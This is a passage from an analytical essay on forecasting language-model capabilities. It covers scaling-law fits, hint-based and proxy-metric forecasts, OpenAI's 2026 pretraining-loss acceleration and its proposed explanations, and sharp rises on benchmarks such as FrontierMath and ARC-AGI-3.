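where Q is the score, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the score so that guessing counts as zero. The formula produces an S-shaped rise. If ten times as much compute halves the right-hand side, for example, a score of 10% becomes 32%, and another tenfold increase brings it to 56%.

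The researchers fitted the formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest, on GSM8K, was 5.6. All the models in this test had about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. When the researchers added separate terms for model size and amount of text, they could also forecast results for models with other ratios, with an average error of 1.8 points on runs left out of the fit.

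These results are compatible with the failures on the 46 tasks. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated a short distance, kept the data fixed, and fit the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. That cutoff is sensible because scores near chance are mostly noise, but it means the formula can't forecast a task that none of the small models can do at all.

One way to forecast scores on irregular tasks is to avoid assuming a particular curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a neural network, trained on data from public models, that predicts a model's later scores from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curves. But it needs scores from early in training, so it can't make a forecast before training starts.

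Most of these forecasts also give a single score with no measure of uncertainty, a practice that *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes in earlier work. Its method infers a few underlying abilities from many benchmarks and gives a 95% prediction interval for each score. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual results from two public leaderboards. The intervals were much wider for some benchmarks than for others, so a forecaster can see which predictions are less certain.

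### Getting a signal from models that score near zero

The Delphi family of models shows how much forecasts of loss and forecasts of scores can differ. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one model in the family, reports that the open project recorded a forecast of the largest model's loss in advance. The forecast used 300 times less compute than that model and was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

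Scores on GSM8K were much harder to predict. The largest Delphi model, trained with 10^23 operations, solved 25.9% of the problems, but models below 10^22 operations scored close to zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a standard curve to the models trained with at most 10^20 operations, and the curve's forecast was 13 points too low. Including models trained with up to 10^22 operations reduced the error by only one point.

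They then made the test easier by giving the models hints. One version gives the model the first part of a worked solution, and another gives it the whole solution with some words hidden. With half the words hidden, every Delphi model from 9 × 10^18 operations upward scored above 7%. A third version mixes the model's predictions for each next token with those of a stronger model that has the solution in its prompt.

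More help raised scores smoothly, in much the same way as more compute. The researchers could therefore describe both with one formula, which in its simplest form is:

score = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and the three β values come from the fit. The ratio β₂/β₁ is the number of tenfold increases in compute that raise the score as much as one unit of help. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling to the score. To forecast the original benchmark, the researchers set H to zero and C to the large model's compute.

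With the third kind of hint, the models trained with at most 10^20 operations were enough to predict the largest model's score to within 3 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. The other benchmarks were AIME, a mathematics competition, and part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions.

The standard forecast for Delphi failed because the test was too hard to show progress in the small models, not because the forecast omitted a cause of the large model's ability. The models in the family differed mainly in scale, and a better measurement of the same models removed most of the error. This result still calls for some caution, because the large models already existed and van Adrichem and colleagues chose the shape of their formula after examining scores across the whole range of sizes. The method also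 requires a worked solution to every problem, which may not exist for the tasks that people most want to forecast.

### Tuning and the limits of small experiments

Some small models mislead because researchers trained them with poorly chosen hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as how far each step adjusts the parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how much these settings affect a scaling law for loss. They fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked its prediction against a model with 268 million.

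With only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

Other researchers had found that scaling laws based on models with fewer than about 100 million parameters were unreliable, and many concluded that useful experiments needed larger models. This result suggests that the cause was poor tuning. The evidence is unusually direct, because the experiments varied the amount of tuning and the law appeared when there was enough. As in several of the engineering cases, the first explanation of the failure seems to have been wrong.

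Forecasts for much larger models can be unreliable even when the small models are well tuned. *Small-Scale Experiments* compares several scaling laws, each fitted to a separate sample of 128 runs at the same four small sizes. Their predictions agreed near those sizes but diverged at larger ones, mainly because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. Small models' losses are too far above that floor to show where it is. In a comparison of two model designs, one seemed likely to come out ahead if both had the same floor, but the other seemed likely to overtake it eventually if each had its own.

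Lourie and colleagues defend loss as a guide to capability when the pretraining data stays the same. In that case, models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities, even when their sizes, designs and tokenizers differ. Changing the data breaks the relationship. This seriously limits the use of loss in forecasting a new frontier model, since Patel and Han found that better data had contributed more to progress in pretraining than better recipes had.

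### Proxy metrics

A proxy metric replaces the benchmark score with something easier to measure that correlates with it. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models expert solutions and measured how well the models predicted each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the next step when given the earlier ones.

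Each of the 80 metrics combined one of ten basic measurements, such as how often the expert's next token was among the model's five most likely choices, with one of eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving more weight to rare ones. The "experts" in the tests were other language models.

The first test was to rank 18 reasoning models on difficult benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming. The researchers trained a ranking formula on four benchmarks and tried it on two others. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true order, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Ranking the models by ordinary loss on web text gave a correlation of only 0.36. The models came from six families with different training, so this weaker result fits the finding that equal loss implies equal ability only when the data is the same.

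In another test, they ranked 25 collections of training text by how well a billion-parameter model would perform after training on each. Using very small models and a single proxy metric, they ordered more than 85% of the pairs correctly with about 1/100,000 of the larger model's compute. Matching that accuracy by testing small models directly on the benchmarks took roughly 10,000 times as much compute.

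Both of those tests compare candidates, whereas Patel and colleagues forecast actual scores. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps and predicted scores at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The typical error across ten benchmarks was 2.4 points using proxy metrics, 5.9 using loss and 5.5 using compute.

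The proxy metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, and some of the differences were large in both directions. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, the proxy forecast was off by 0.3 points and the loss forecast by 9.4. On OpenBookQA, another science test, the proxy forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exact. A forecaster would not know in advance on which benchmarks the proxy metrics would do better.

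All the score forecasts come from a single training run, and they start when the run is about 6% complete. The ten benchmarks are fairly simple multiple-choice tests. The researchers did not try to forecast accuracy on the harder reasoning benchmarks, and they tested no tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

### The best score at a given amount of compute

All these methods either ignore post-training or assume that it stays the same. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) let it vary. They collected scores for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others, most of which various developers had post-trained in their own ways. They asked how well the best models do at each level of pretraining compute.

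They defined "best" as the 98th percentile because the single highest score might be a fluke. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped boundary that about 98% of models should fall below. At 10^24 operations, for example, the boundary is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems.

To see whether the boundaries held over time, they fitted each one to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four benchmarks, covering knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, IFEval were the main exceptions, with more than the intended 2% of newer models scoring above the old boundary.

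Stability on four benchmarks is limited evidence, because each check looked only about three months ahead and covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had also used. The checks therefore did not test extrapolation to larger models. Even a boundary that ignored compute was off by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped one. A longer check, on 2,400 more open models released up to March 2026, is more reassuring. The old boundaries still held for the best of these models, with exceptions mainly in mathematics.

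In an analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best models with 13 billion parameters went from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, the estimate rose from 15% to 52%. Better post-training probably explains part of these gains, but newer models of the same size may also have been trained on far more text, and so used more pretraining compute. When the researchers held compute fixed instead, the estimated best mathematics scores rose mainly at the high end of the compute range.

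A boundary of this kind describes what developers have achieved with current methods, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a new training recipe or architecture could raise it. They would notice the change only after too many new models had exceeded the old boundary. The boundary also excludes the top 2% of models by design, and a model that surprises people is likely to be among them.

### What each method holds fixed

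The table lists each method's inputs and what it assumes will stay the same. "Left out" means the forecast applies to the model before post-training.

| Method | Input | Data mix | Post-training | Tools and inference compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 | Losses and pass rates of smaller models | Same training method at every size | Left out | No tools; fixed test procedure |
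| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Compute, loss on correct answers, scores of older models | Fixed in the first step; Llama 2 differs in the second | Left out | No tools; fixed test procedure |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Training compute, or model size and amount of text | Fixed | Left out | No tools; number of attempts can vary for programming |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Smaller models' scores with and without hints | Fixed within a family | Left out for Delphi; similar within each other family | Fixed prompt and sampling |
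| *Small-Scale Experiments* | Losses of small, well-tuned models | Fixed | Left out | Not relevant to loss |
| Patel and colleagues, score forecasts | Early copies of the same model, expert solutions | Fixed by the run | Left out | No tools; fixed test procedure |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining compute | Varies between models | Included, as developers practised it at the time | Fixed test procedure |

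Forecasters hold these things fixed to isolate the effect of scale, but comparing the models can't reveal the effect of something they all share. The Navy's forecast for Bravo, scaled up from the Nevada explosion, had a similar weakness.

How much post-training matters depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues compared pretrained models with the best post-trained models at the same compute. On MMLU-Pro the pretrained models scored nearly as well, so an accurate forecast of a pretrained model's score would also have been close for the finished model. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval they scored far lower. A developer could forecast a pretrained model's mathematics score perfectly and still have little idea how well the released model would do, particularly if it was later trained with reinforcement learning.

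Inference compute can also separate the two, though forecasters can account for some of it. Krajewski and colleagues added the number of attempts to their formula, which then predicted success on HumanEval with an average error of 2.8 points on runs that used more training compute or more attempts than the runs it was fitted to. This approach works when the developer knows how many attempts the system will make and can check the answers automatically. None of the seven methods forecasts what a model can do with a web browser, a code editor or hours of unsupervised work.

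Whether a miss of this kind involves a neglected mechanism depends on what the forecaster was predicting. If OpenAI or Meta correctly forecasts a pretrained model's score, a higher score from the finished product doesn't contradict the forecast. But someone who uses the same number to predict the product's score has left out post-training, a cause that every developer knows about.

That explanation is easier to check than most, because the developer has the model from before post-training and can give both versions the same test. But part of the difference in their scores can come from better elicitation of an ability the model already had, as the Qwen2.5 experiment with MMLU's answer format suggests.

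## The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pretraining loss almost exactly. In November 2026 it published the losses of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5. Outsiders were surprised that the loss barely changed for nearly three years after GPT-4 and then fell quickly. The cause is still disputed.

OpenAI had tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, the test text has been a fixed sample of internal code that OpenAI keeps out of its training data. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures help competitors, but he wants developers to share a measure of progress, which they could also use to set limits on AI.

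The table combines values from The Rupture Brief and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability the model gives to the correct token.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the right token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40% |
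| The level at which groundbreaking mathematical results began | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The differences are averages per token, so even small ones add up over a passage. Over 100 typical tokens of code, a model with a loss of 0.76 assigns the actual text about 3 million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

### The size of the break

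Soon after OpenAI published the data, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measured the change in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper plots the losses against the models' release dates and fits a line with one bend, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

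The ratio is uncertain because it depends on a handful of models released in 2026. METR puts it at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Release dates are also an imperfect measure of when progress happened. If OpenAI began releasing its models sooner after training them, the loss would seem to fall faster for a while even if research had not sped up.

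Before the break, the loss also fell less steadily than METR's straight line shows. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out no more than about a year apart. That drop is about as large as the whole decline in METR's line before the break, and the loss fell at least half as fast then as in 2026. Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and dates the renewed improvement from GPT-5.3. An explanation of the break therefore has to account for the flat stretch as well as the fall that followed it.

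### Why scaling laws suggest a slowdown

A standard scaling law predicts that loss falls more and more slowly if compute grows at a steady rate, because each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the reducible loss that remains.

For compute alone to make the loss fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of compute would have to grow at least seven times as fast. A developer that had been increasing its training compute tenfold every two years would now have to do so about every three and a half months, which nobody could keep up for long.

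But a scaling law relates loss to compute, not date. If a developer stops making its training runs bigger for two years and then makes several much bigger ones, its losses can plateau and then drop steeply over time while all lying on a single scaling curve. METR's fit alone doesn't show whether this happened or whether there was a change in how efficiently OpenAI turns compute into lower loss.

### A return to larger training runs

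The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that, roughly, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. In gw's account, the company then applied two years of accumulated research all at once and used computing power that had built up in the meantime for several larger runs.

gw's main evidence is a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about a model code-named Spud, which dates from around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's line. Brockman described Spud as two years of research progress coming to fruition at the same time. The timing of the next model also fits. gw infers that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, while outside estimates put the length of the largest training runs at three or four months. That leaves enough time for another full run.

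SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, independently supports the idea that the plateau reflected OpenAI's choices. It writes that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o "were built to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, not smarter." This differs a little from gw's account, in which OpenAI failed to build a stronger base model, because it suggests OpenAI wasn't trying to. A flat loss would be unsurprising under either account.

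OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a larger model, in early 2025. Mowshowitz reads the data as putting its loss close to that of GPT-5.5, which came after the break. So OpenAI could apparently reach a much lower loss during the flat period when it trained a larger model.

gw doesn't claim that the explanation is definitely true, only that it is the null hypothesis that others have to beat, and criticizes METR for leaving it out of its analysis. That seems fair. It relies on causes that were already known, and it explains the plateau and the drop together. Its weakness is that no compute figures accompany the losses, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much larger the new runs were. It also combines larger runs with delayed research, and the data can't separate two changes that arrived in the same model.

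### Better methods, better data and help from AI

Better algorithms or data would lower the loss even if compute stayed the same. Patel and Han's experiments showed that such gains can be large, but the gains they found came over six years in very small models, so they are not evidence of a sudden speed-up in 2026. Brockman's remark is more direct evidence, though it describes a delay in using research rather than a faster pace of discovery.

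AI systems may also have helped to make the improvements. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. In an assessment published in November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's AI research. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that, if the assessment is taken at face value, the effect is already much larger than he had expected. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) quotes a statement in which METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, and Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's informal *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual researcher at Anthropic gets done.

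None of this evidence concerns OpenAI's pretraining, and it is hard to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its assessment. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers METR quoted named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest.

OpenAI's published figures on its own research work make it less likely that AI was doing most of the research. Naam compares them with an extrapolation from benchmarks, which implied that by September 2026 the best models could do tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, with an 80% success rate. OpenAI's central estimate for real work inside the company was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. This doesn't rule out a substantial effect, because models that can't reliably finish a long task unaided may still save researchers a great deal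 of time on short ones.

The timing is a bigger problem, and it makes AI help a poor explanation for the start of the fall, although AI help could have contributed to the later models. If a large training run takes three or four months, OpenAI must have settled the methods for a model released in February or March 2026 by about autumn 2025. dprkay expects a delay before better AI tools visibly affect progress, and guesses that improved algorithms take three to six months longer to show up in pretraining than in post-training. Pachocki himself places the main effect in the future, writing that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

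The explanations have different implications for the next model. If OpenAI was catching up after a lost period, the fast pace should end once it has used up the accumulated research and spare computing power. If AI is making the research faster, the pace could continue or increase. Anyone who extends METR's steeper line is implicitly assuming that the catch-up explanation is wrong.

### Possible measurement problems

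The break might come partly from the test itself. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, the philosopher who co-wrote the paper on flawed risk estimates, worries that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. Every model is tested on the same sample, so an unusually easy or hard one would affect them all. The small size is more of a problem if the sample happens to contain kinds of code that newer models handle especially well.

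Ord has also objected that recent models train with more focus on code. Their loss on code would then fall faster than their loss on other text, and the graph would exaggerate the general improvement. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested whether the choice of text matters. He measured the loss of the base model underlying each of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all newer than the models' training data. The losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed when he switched between them.

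This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't remove it. Ivanov combined three datasets in each mixture, and the correlations between individual datasets were not always as strong. OpenAI's published curve uses a single source, code written inside the company. Results from a group of open models can't show whether OpenAI's recent training data has made that code easier to predict.

A change of tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, could also distort the curve. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to o200k, which has a larger vocabulary, for GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures are not adjusted for this switch. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, so each one is harder to predict. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 90. If the old tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens,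 the average loss is 0.90. If the new one splits it into 95, the average rises to about 0.95, although the model predicts the passage equally well.

The error would therefore make GPT-4o and its successors look worse relative to GPT-4 than they were. It could hide some progress in 2024 and make the plateau look flatter, which would exaggerate METR's ratio. It can't explain why the loss fell in 2026, two years after the switch, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again and the new one produced shorter tokens. Ivanov avoided the problem in his own comparison by using a version of the loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

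### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. Like OpenAI, Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so values on the two companies' curves can't be compared, though the curves' shapes are still informative.

METR then updated its November post. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

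The comparison supports gw's account of the plateau. If pretraining had become harder for everyone between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's curve should have flattened too. The long pause seems to have been specific to OpenAI, and a developer that has paused has more room for a sudden improvement. But catching up after a pause can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster. If that smaller change is real, something the two companies share may have contributed, such as new chips, better data or help from AI. The comparison also makes it less likely that OpenAI's faster fall is entirely an artefact of its particular code sample. However, both companies test on code, so Ord's objection about training on more code could apply to both.

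### Why capability indices show no matching break

A lower loss generally goes with greater ability, so one would expect measures of capability to have risen faster from early 2026 as well. METR checked the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, and a similar index of its own. Neither shows a break in its trend at that time, although the ECI had begun rising faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

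Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December, part of a series that METR describes in *Notes* as "Rough/unpolished research updates and speculation." According to Techkoll's summary, they argue that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens, such as a long chain of reasoning. Both abilities affect benchmark scores, because the two indices let models write as much as is useful. Pretraining loss measures only the first, since reasoning before an answer doesn't lower it.

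OpenAI's models may have relied on the two abilities in different proportions over time. In 2024 and 2025 they learned to make better use of output tokens, which raised the indices while the loss stayed flat. In 2026 the loss fell, which accounted for more of the gain. This shift could have kept the indices rising at a fairly constant rate throughout.

Comparisons between models support the first half of this. GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, have nearly the same loss, but according to The Rupture Brief, their capability scores in Kaplan's post are 127 and 142.5. Epoch AI estimates that the best models' ECI scores rise by 16.6 points a year, so the 15.5-point gap equals about 11 months of progress. Ivanov found a similar effect in open models. His formula for predicting a model's ECI score from its loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. Among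 models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of their progress came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models like OpenAI's.

The second half is less certain. For the indices to show no break, the gains from output tokens must have slowed by about enough to offset the larger gains from pretraining, and at about the same time. That would be a coincidence unless OpenAI moved limited staff and computing power from one kind of training to the other, which might produce such a trade-off.

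Other explanations don't depend on that coincidence. dprkay suggests that the ECI may tend to form straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, and developers train models in response to the benchmarks. The error bars on the scores are also large, so a real change in pace could take some time to show. Or getting better at predicting OpenAI's code may not have improved benchmark scores much, as Ord's objection would suggest. METR's hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence doesn't yet favour it over these.

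### Whether anyone had forecast the numbers

The faster fall doesn't meet the first of the four conditions for a neglected mechanism, because nobody seems to have published a forecast of these losses. Outsiders could hardly have made one, since OpenAI kept the test sample and the results private until November 2026. METR drew its slow line through the early models after seeing all the data, so the line shows a trend that someone might have extended rather than an actual prediction. The expectation of a slowdown, which was based on scaling laws, included no numbers or dates.

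The second condition also fails, because without a forecast there is no range for the result to fall outside. OpenAI may not have been surprised. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, without using any results from that run. If it did the same for its 2026 models, those predictions could have been just as accurate. In that case, the people surprised would have been those who didn't know how much compute OpenAI was using or what improvements its researchers had accumulated.

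Whether the third condition is met depends on which explanation is right. If larger training runs caused most of the fall, an outsider who extended the plateau would have used the wrong value for compute, which every scaling law includes. Help from AI would be a better candidate for a neglected mechanism, because a forecast based on past human research could easily have left it out. But no one has shown that adding this cause, or any of the others, back into the forecast closes the gap, so the fourth condition isn't met either.

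Pachocki's statements about the future are closer to forecasts. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At METR's recent pace, a model at 0.70 would follow one at 0.76 within about five months, so the loss may reach that range soon. But his statements would be hard to grade, because he names no task or score that could show they were wrong.

Cotra and Denain think more data would help to interpret the break. The most useful would probably be the same graph with training compute in place of dates, which Raschka asks for. If the models before and after February 2026 lie on one curve, larger runs are enough to explain the fall. If the newer models lie well below the older models' curve, OpenAI's methods or data must have improved, or the test has become easier for its models. The graph still wouldn't show how much of any improvement in methods came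 from AI. For that, OpenAI would have to say which changes it made and whether people or AI thought of them.

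## Benchmark jumps and the causes proposed for them

Capability indices show no trend break in early 2026, but scores on some individual benchmarks have risen from near zero to 70% or more in under two years. The table lists three of the largest jumps.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Known change in the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | Epoch AI revised the problems |
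| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1%, March 2026 | 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one, November 2026 | The adapted setup suits OpenAI's models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8%, early 2025 | 74.2%, November 2026 | The later model could use tools |

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised tier and solved the one problem in it that no AI had solved before. Removing problems with faulty answer keys can raise a score without any change in the model, but this could explain a rise of more than 90 points only if most of the original tier had been faulty. Some model had already solved each of the other problems in at least one attempt, so part of the jump came from one model solving in a single test what several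 models had solved between them.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in small game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules by acting. People could solve every environment when the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026. Both November scores in the table are for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup and nearly 30 points less on the standard one. Because only the setup changed, this gap is an unusually clean measurement of elicitation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, higher than Astra.

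Phan and colleagues (January 2025) reported the 8% in *Humanity's Last Exam*, for models working without tools. The 74.2% is Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5.2, from *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). A model that can search the web or run code will answer some questions it would otherwise get wrong, so the rise reflects both a better model and access to tools.

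The first score on Humanity's Last Exam was also low by design. Phan and colleagues tried candidate questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. Benchmark makers generally want a test that current models fail, because a test that models already pass is of little use. Selecting questions this way keeps first scores close to zero, so later models can improve by almost the full range of the scale.

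### How steady progress can produce a jump

A benchmark score can leap even if the model's underlying ability improves at a constant rate. Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability relies on a formula from educational testing that shows why:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The S-shaped function σ turns the result into a probability, which is 50% when ability equals difficulty.

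Suppose every question in a benchmark has the same difficulty and a is 1. A model whose ability is 3 units below the difficulty scores 5%. If developers raise its ability by 2 units at a time, the score rises to 27%, then 73%, then 95%. The middle step adds 46 points and the others 22 each, although ability improves by the same amount each time. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, which makes the rise gentler.

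The ECI avoids much of this distortion because its benchmarks differ in difficulty. Its units are arbitrary; Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them.

The best public score on the index rose 15 points, from 147.5 to 162.5, between June 2025 and June 2026, a period that covers most of the FrontierMath jump. That is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the whole period since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The index isn't independent of the jump, because it includes FrontierMath. Still, explaining the jump doesn't seem to require a cause that first appeared in 2025 or 2026. A forecaster who had extended the index's trend and known how difficult Tier 4 was could have expected a similar jump.

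A benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate when every model scores near zero. The results then show only that the benchmark is well above current ability, and a few lucky or unlucky answers can shift the estimate considerably. Van Adrichem and colleagues had the same problem with small models and used hints to get around it.

The index also changes as Epoch AI adds results. An earlier set of scores put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0, but the later set puts them at 153.1 and 153.3, which reverses their order. Differences of a point or two between models are therefore too small to need an explanation.

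### GPT-4o and o3

Kaplan's December 2026 post used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. GPT-4o and o3 scored 127 and 149 on it, though their pretraining losses were nearly equal. The losses and AECI scores below are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese account of that post. The last column gives Epoch AI's scores for the same models, with 90% ranges.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
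| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |

OpenAI released GPT-4o and o3 11 months apart. The gap between them is 18 points in Epoch AI's scores, rather than 22, and the closest ends of the two models' ranges are still about 15 points apart. In the 14 months before GPT-4o, OpenAI's best score on the ECI had risen by less than 3 points, so the contrast between the two periods holds on either index.

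OpenAI lowered GPT-4.5's loss but didn't train it to reason at length before answering. The model scored about 10 points above GPT-4o on AECI, less than half o3's gain. This suggests that post-training and inference compute contributed more over that period than better pretraining did, although OpenAI may have changed other things about GPT-4.5.

Learning to reason before answering accounts for only part of the gain. Both o1 and o3 reason before they answer, and their losses are almost identical, yet o3 scored 6.5 points higher on AECI. According to oaoage, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Only the last was a reasoning model, so some of the improvement came from other post-training.

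The gain from adding reasoning varied widely between developers. DeepSeek built R1 from its V3 model and released it less than four weeks after V3. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3 on the ECI. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored only 1 point above the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, well within the uncertainty. The first full o1 scored about 14 points above GPT-4o. A forecaster who knew in early 2025 that a developer was about to add reasoning would still have had little idea how much the model's score would rise.

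These comparisons can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of inference compute, because the reasoning models had more of both. The two also work together, since reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning, which takes more compute to produce. OpenAI could learn more by retesting o3 with several different limits on how long it can reason.

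### The acceleration of 2024

A few pairs of models can't show whether progress sped up across the field. Epoch AI examined this in April 2026 with four measures:

- the ECI
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time
- the index of mathematical ability
- an index made from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code and get a score for its accuracy

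For each measure, the researchers compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the results of the following months, added the next observation and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over six months. This is a fairer test than choosing the best fit, because adding a bend to a curve always lets it fit past data at least as well, but a needless bend makes its predictions worse.

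On the first three measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Using more recent data, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gain 14 points a year on the ECI and other models gain 6.

This partly meets the fourth condition for a neglected mechanism, because restoring the distinction between the two kinds of model improved predictions of results that had not been used to fit the curves. However, the researchers chose the distinction after the reasoning models appeared. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the data support a speed-up in progress more strongly than a sudden change in trend at a particular moment.

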